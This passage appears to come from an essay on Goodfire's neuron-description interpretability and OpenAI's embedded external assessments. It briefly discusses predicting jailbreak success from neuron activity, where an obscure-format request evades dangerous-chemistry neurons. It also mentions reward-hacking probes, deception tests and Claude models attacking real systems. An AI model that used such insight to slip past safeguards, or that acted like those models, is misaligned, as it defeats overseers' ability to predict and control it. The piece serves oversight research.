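Goodfire's agents can also write new texts, but they base them on the neurons' descriptions. If a neuron responds to recipes and also to an unknown trigger, an agent given the description "recipes" will write about food. To find the trigger, it would need another source of ideas, such as the neuron's weights or a comparison with an earlier version of the model.

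Several of testingthewaters's proposed tests would show how far descriptions of neurons stay accurate across contexts. In one, researchers invent a random environment whose true state is partly hidden, give the model a list of recent observations from it, and ask for the next one. Because the environment is new, the model has to work out its rules from the prompt. A neuron that agents had described as tracking dates or chess moves might do something different here. System prompts deserve separate tests too, since developers may have trained the model to give them special weight.

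Attempts to get round safety training are the most relevant case for oversight. A researcher could use the neuron descriptions to predict which attacks will make the model comply and which it will refuse, before running them. The attacks would have to be new, and some of the predictions would have to differ from what a person would guess from the prompt. For instance, the researcher might predict from the neurons that a request in an obscure format will get past the model because neurons for dangerous chemistry stay inactive. If that proved correct, it would demonstrate the ability to predict failures that overseers need.

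### OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire

AI companies have invested in interpretability without waiting for this kind of evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

Goodfire's part looks less like an independent evaluation than the others do. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals. The work is mainly meant to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help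 but thinks it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, with findings for both the public and OpenAI. Apollo plans two reports and says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable.

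OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz's account of the reporting says Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The price would have been at least four times the $1.25 billion valuation in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced $150 million in new funding from investors including B Capital, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt.

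Goodfire therefore has a lot to gain if people believe that AI models are understandable. It sells an interpretability platform, Silico, which customers have more reason to buy if they expect to find clear mechanisms inside their models. But the specific claim about neurons could help its competitors. If nobody needs a second model to untangle a network, a rival with access to the weights and capable AI agents can do much of the same work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason to want outside replications, which are possible because its published results concern open models.

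OpenAI's decision to work with Goodfire isn't an endorsement of Cammarata's theory, even though Altman took a particular interest in his work. OpenAI's description mentions model internals, not neurons, and Goodfire could do the job largely with probes like the ones it built for reward hacking. Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey says its interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into understandable parts, but over the past year has put more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring activations and investigating why models misbehaved, such as when Claude models attacked real computer systems.

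Readable neurons could help with both of those jobs without a complete explanation of the network. An investigator who wants to know whether a model realised that its target was real can begin with the neurons that were active when it decided to attack. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may also show whether its methods work on a leading company's unreleased models, which outsiders can't check. How much the public learns about that will depend on what Goodfire publishes.
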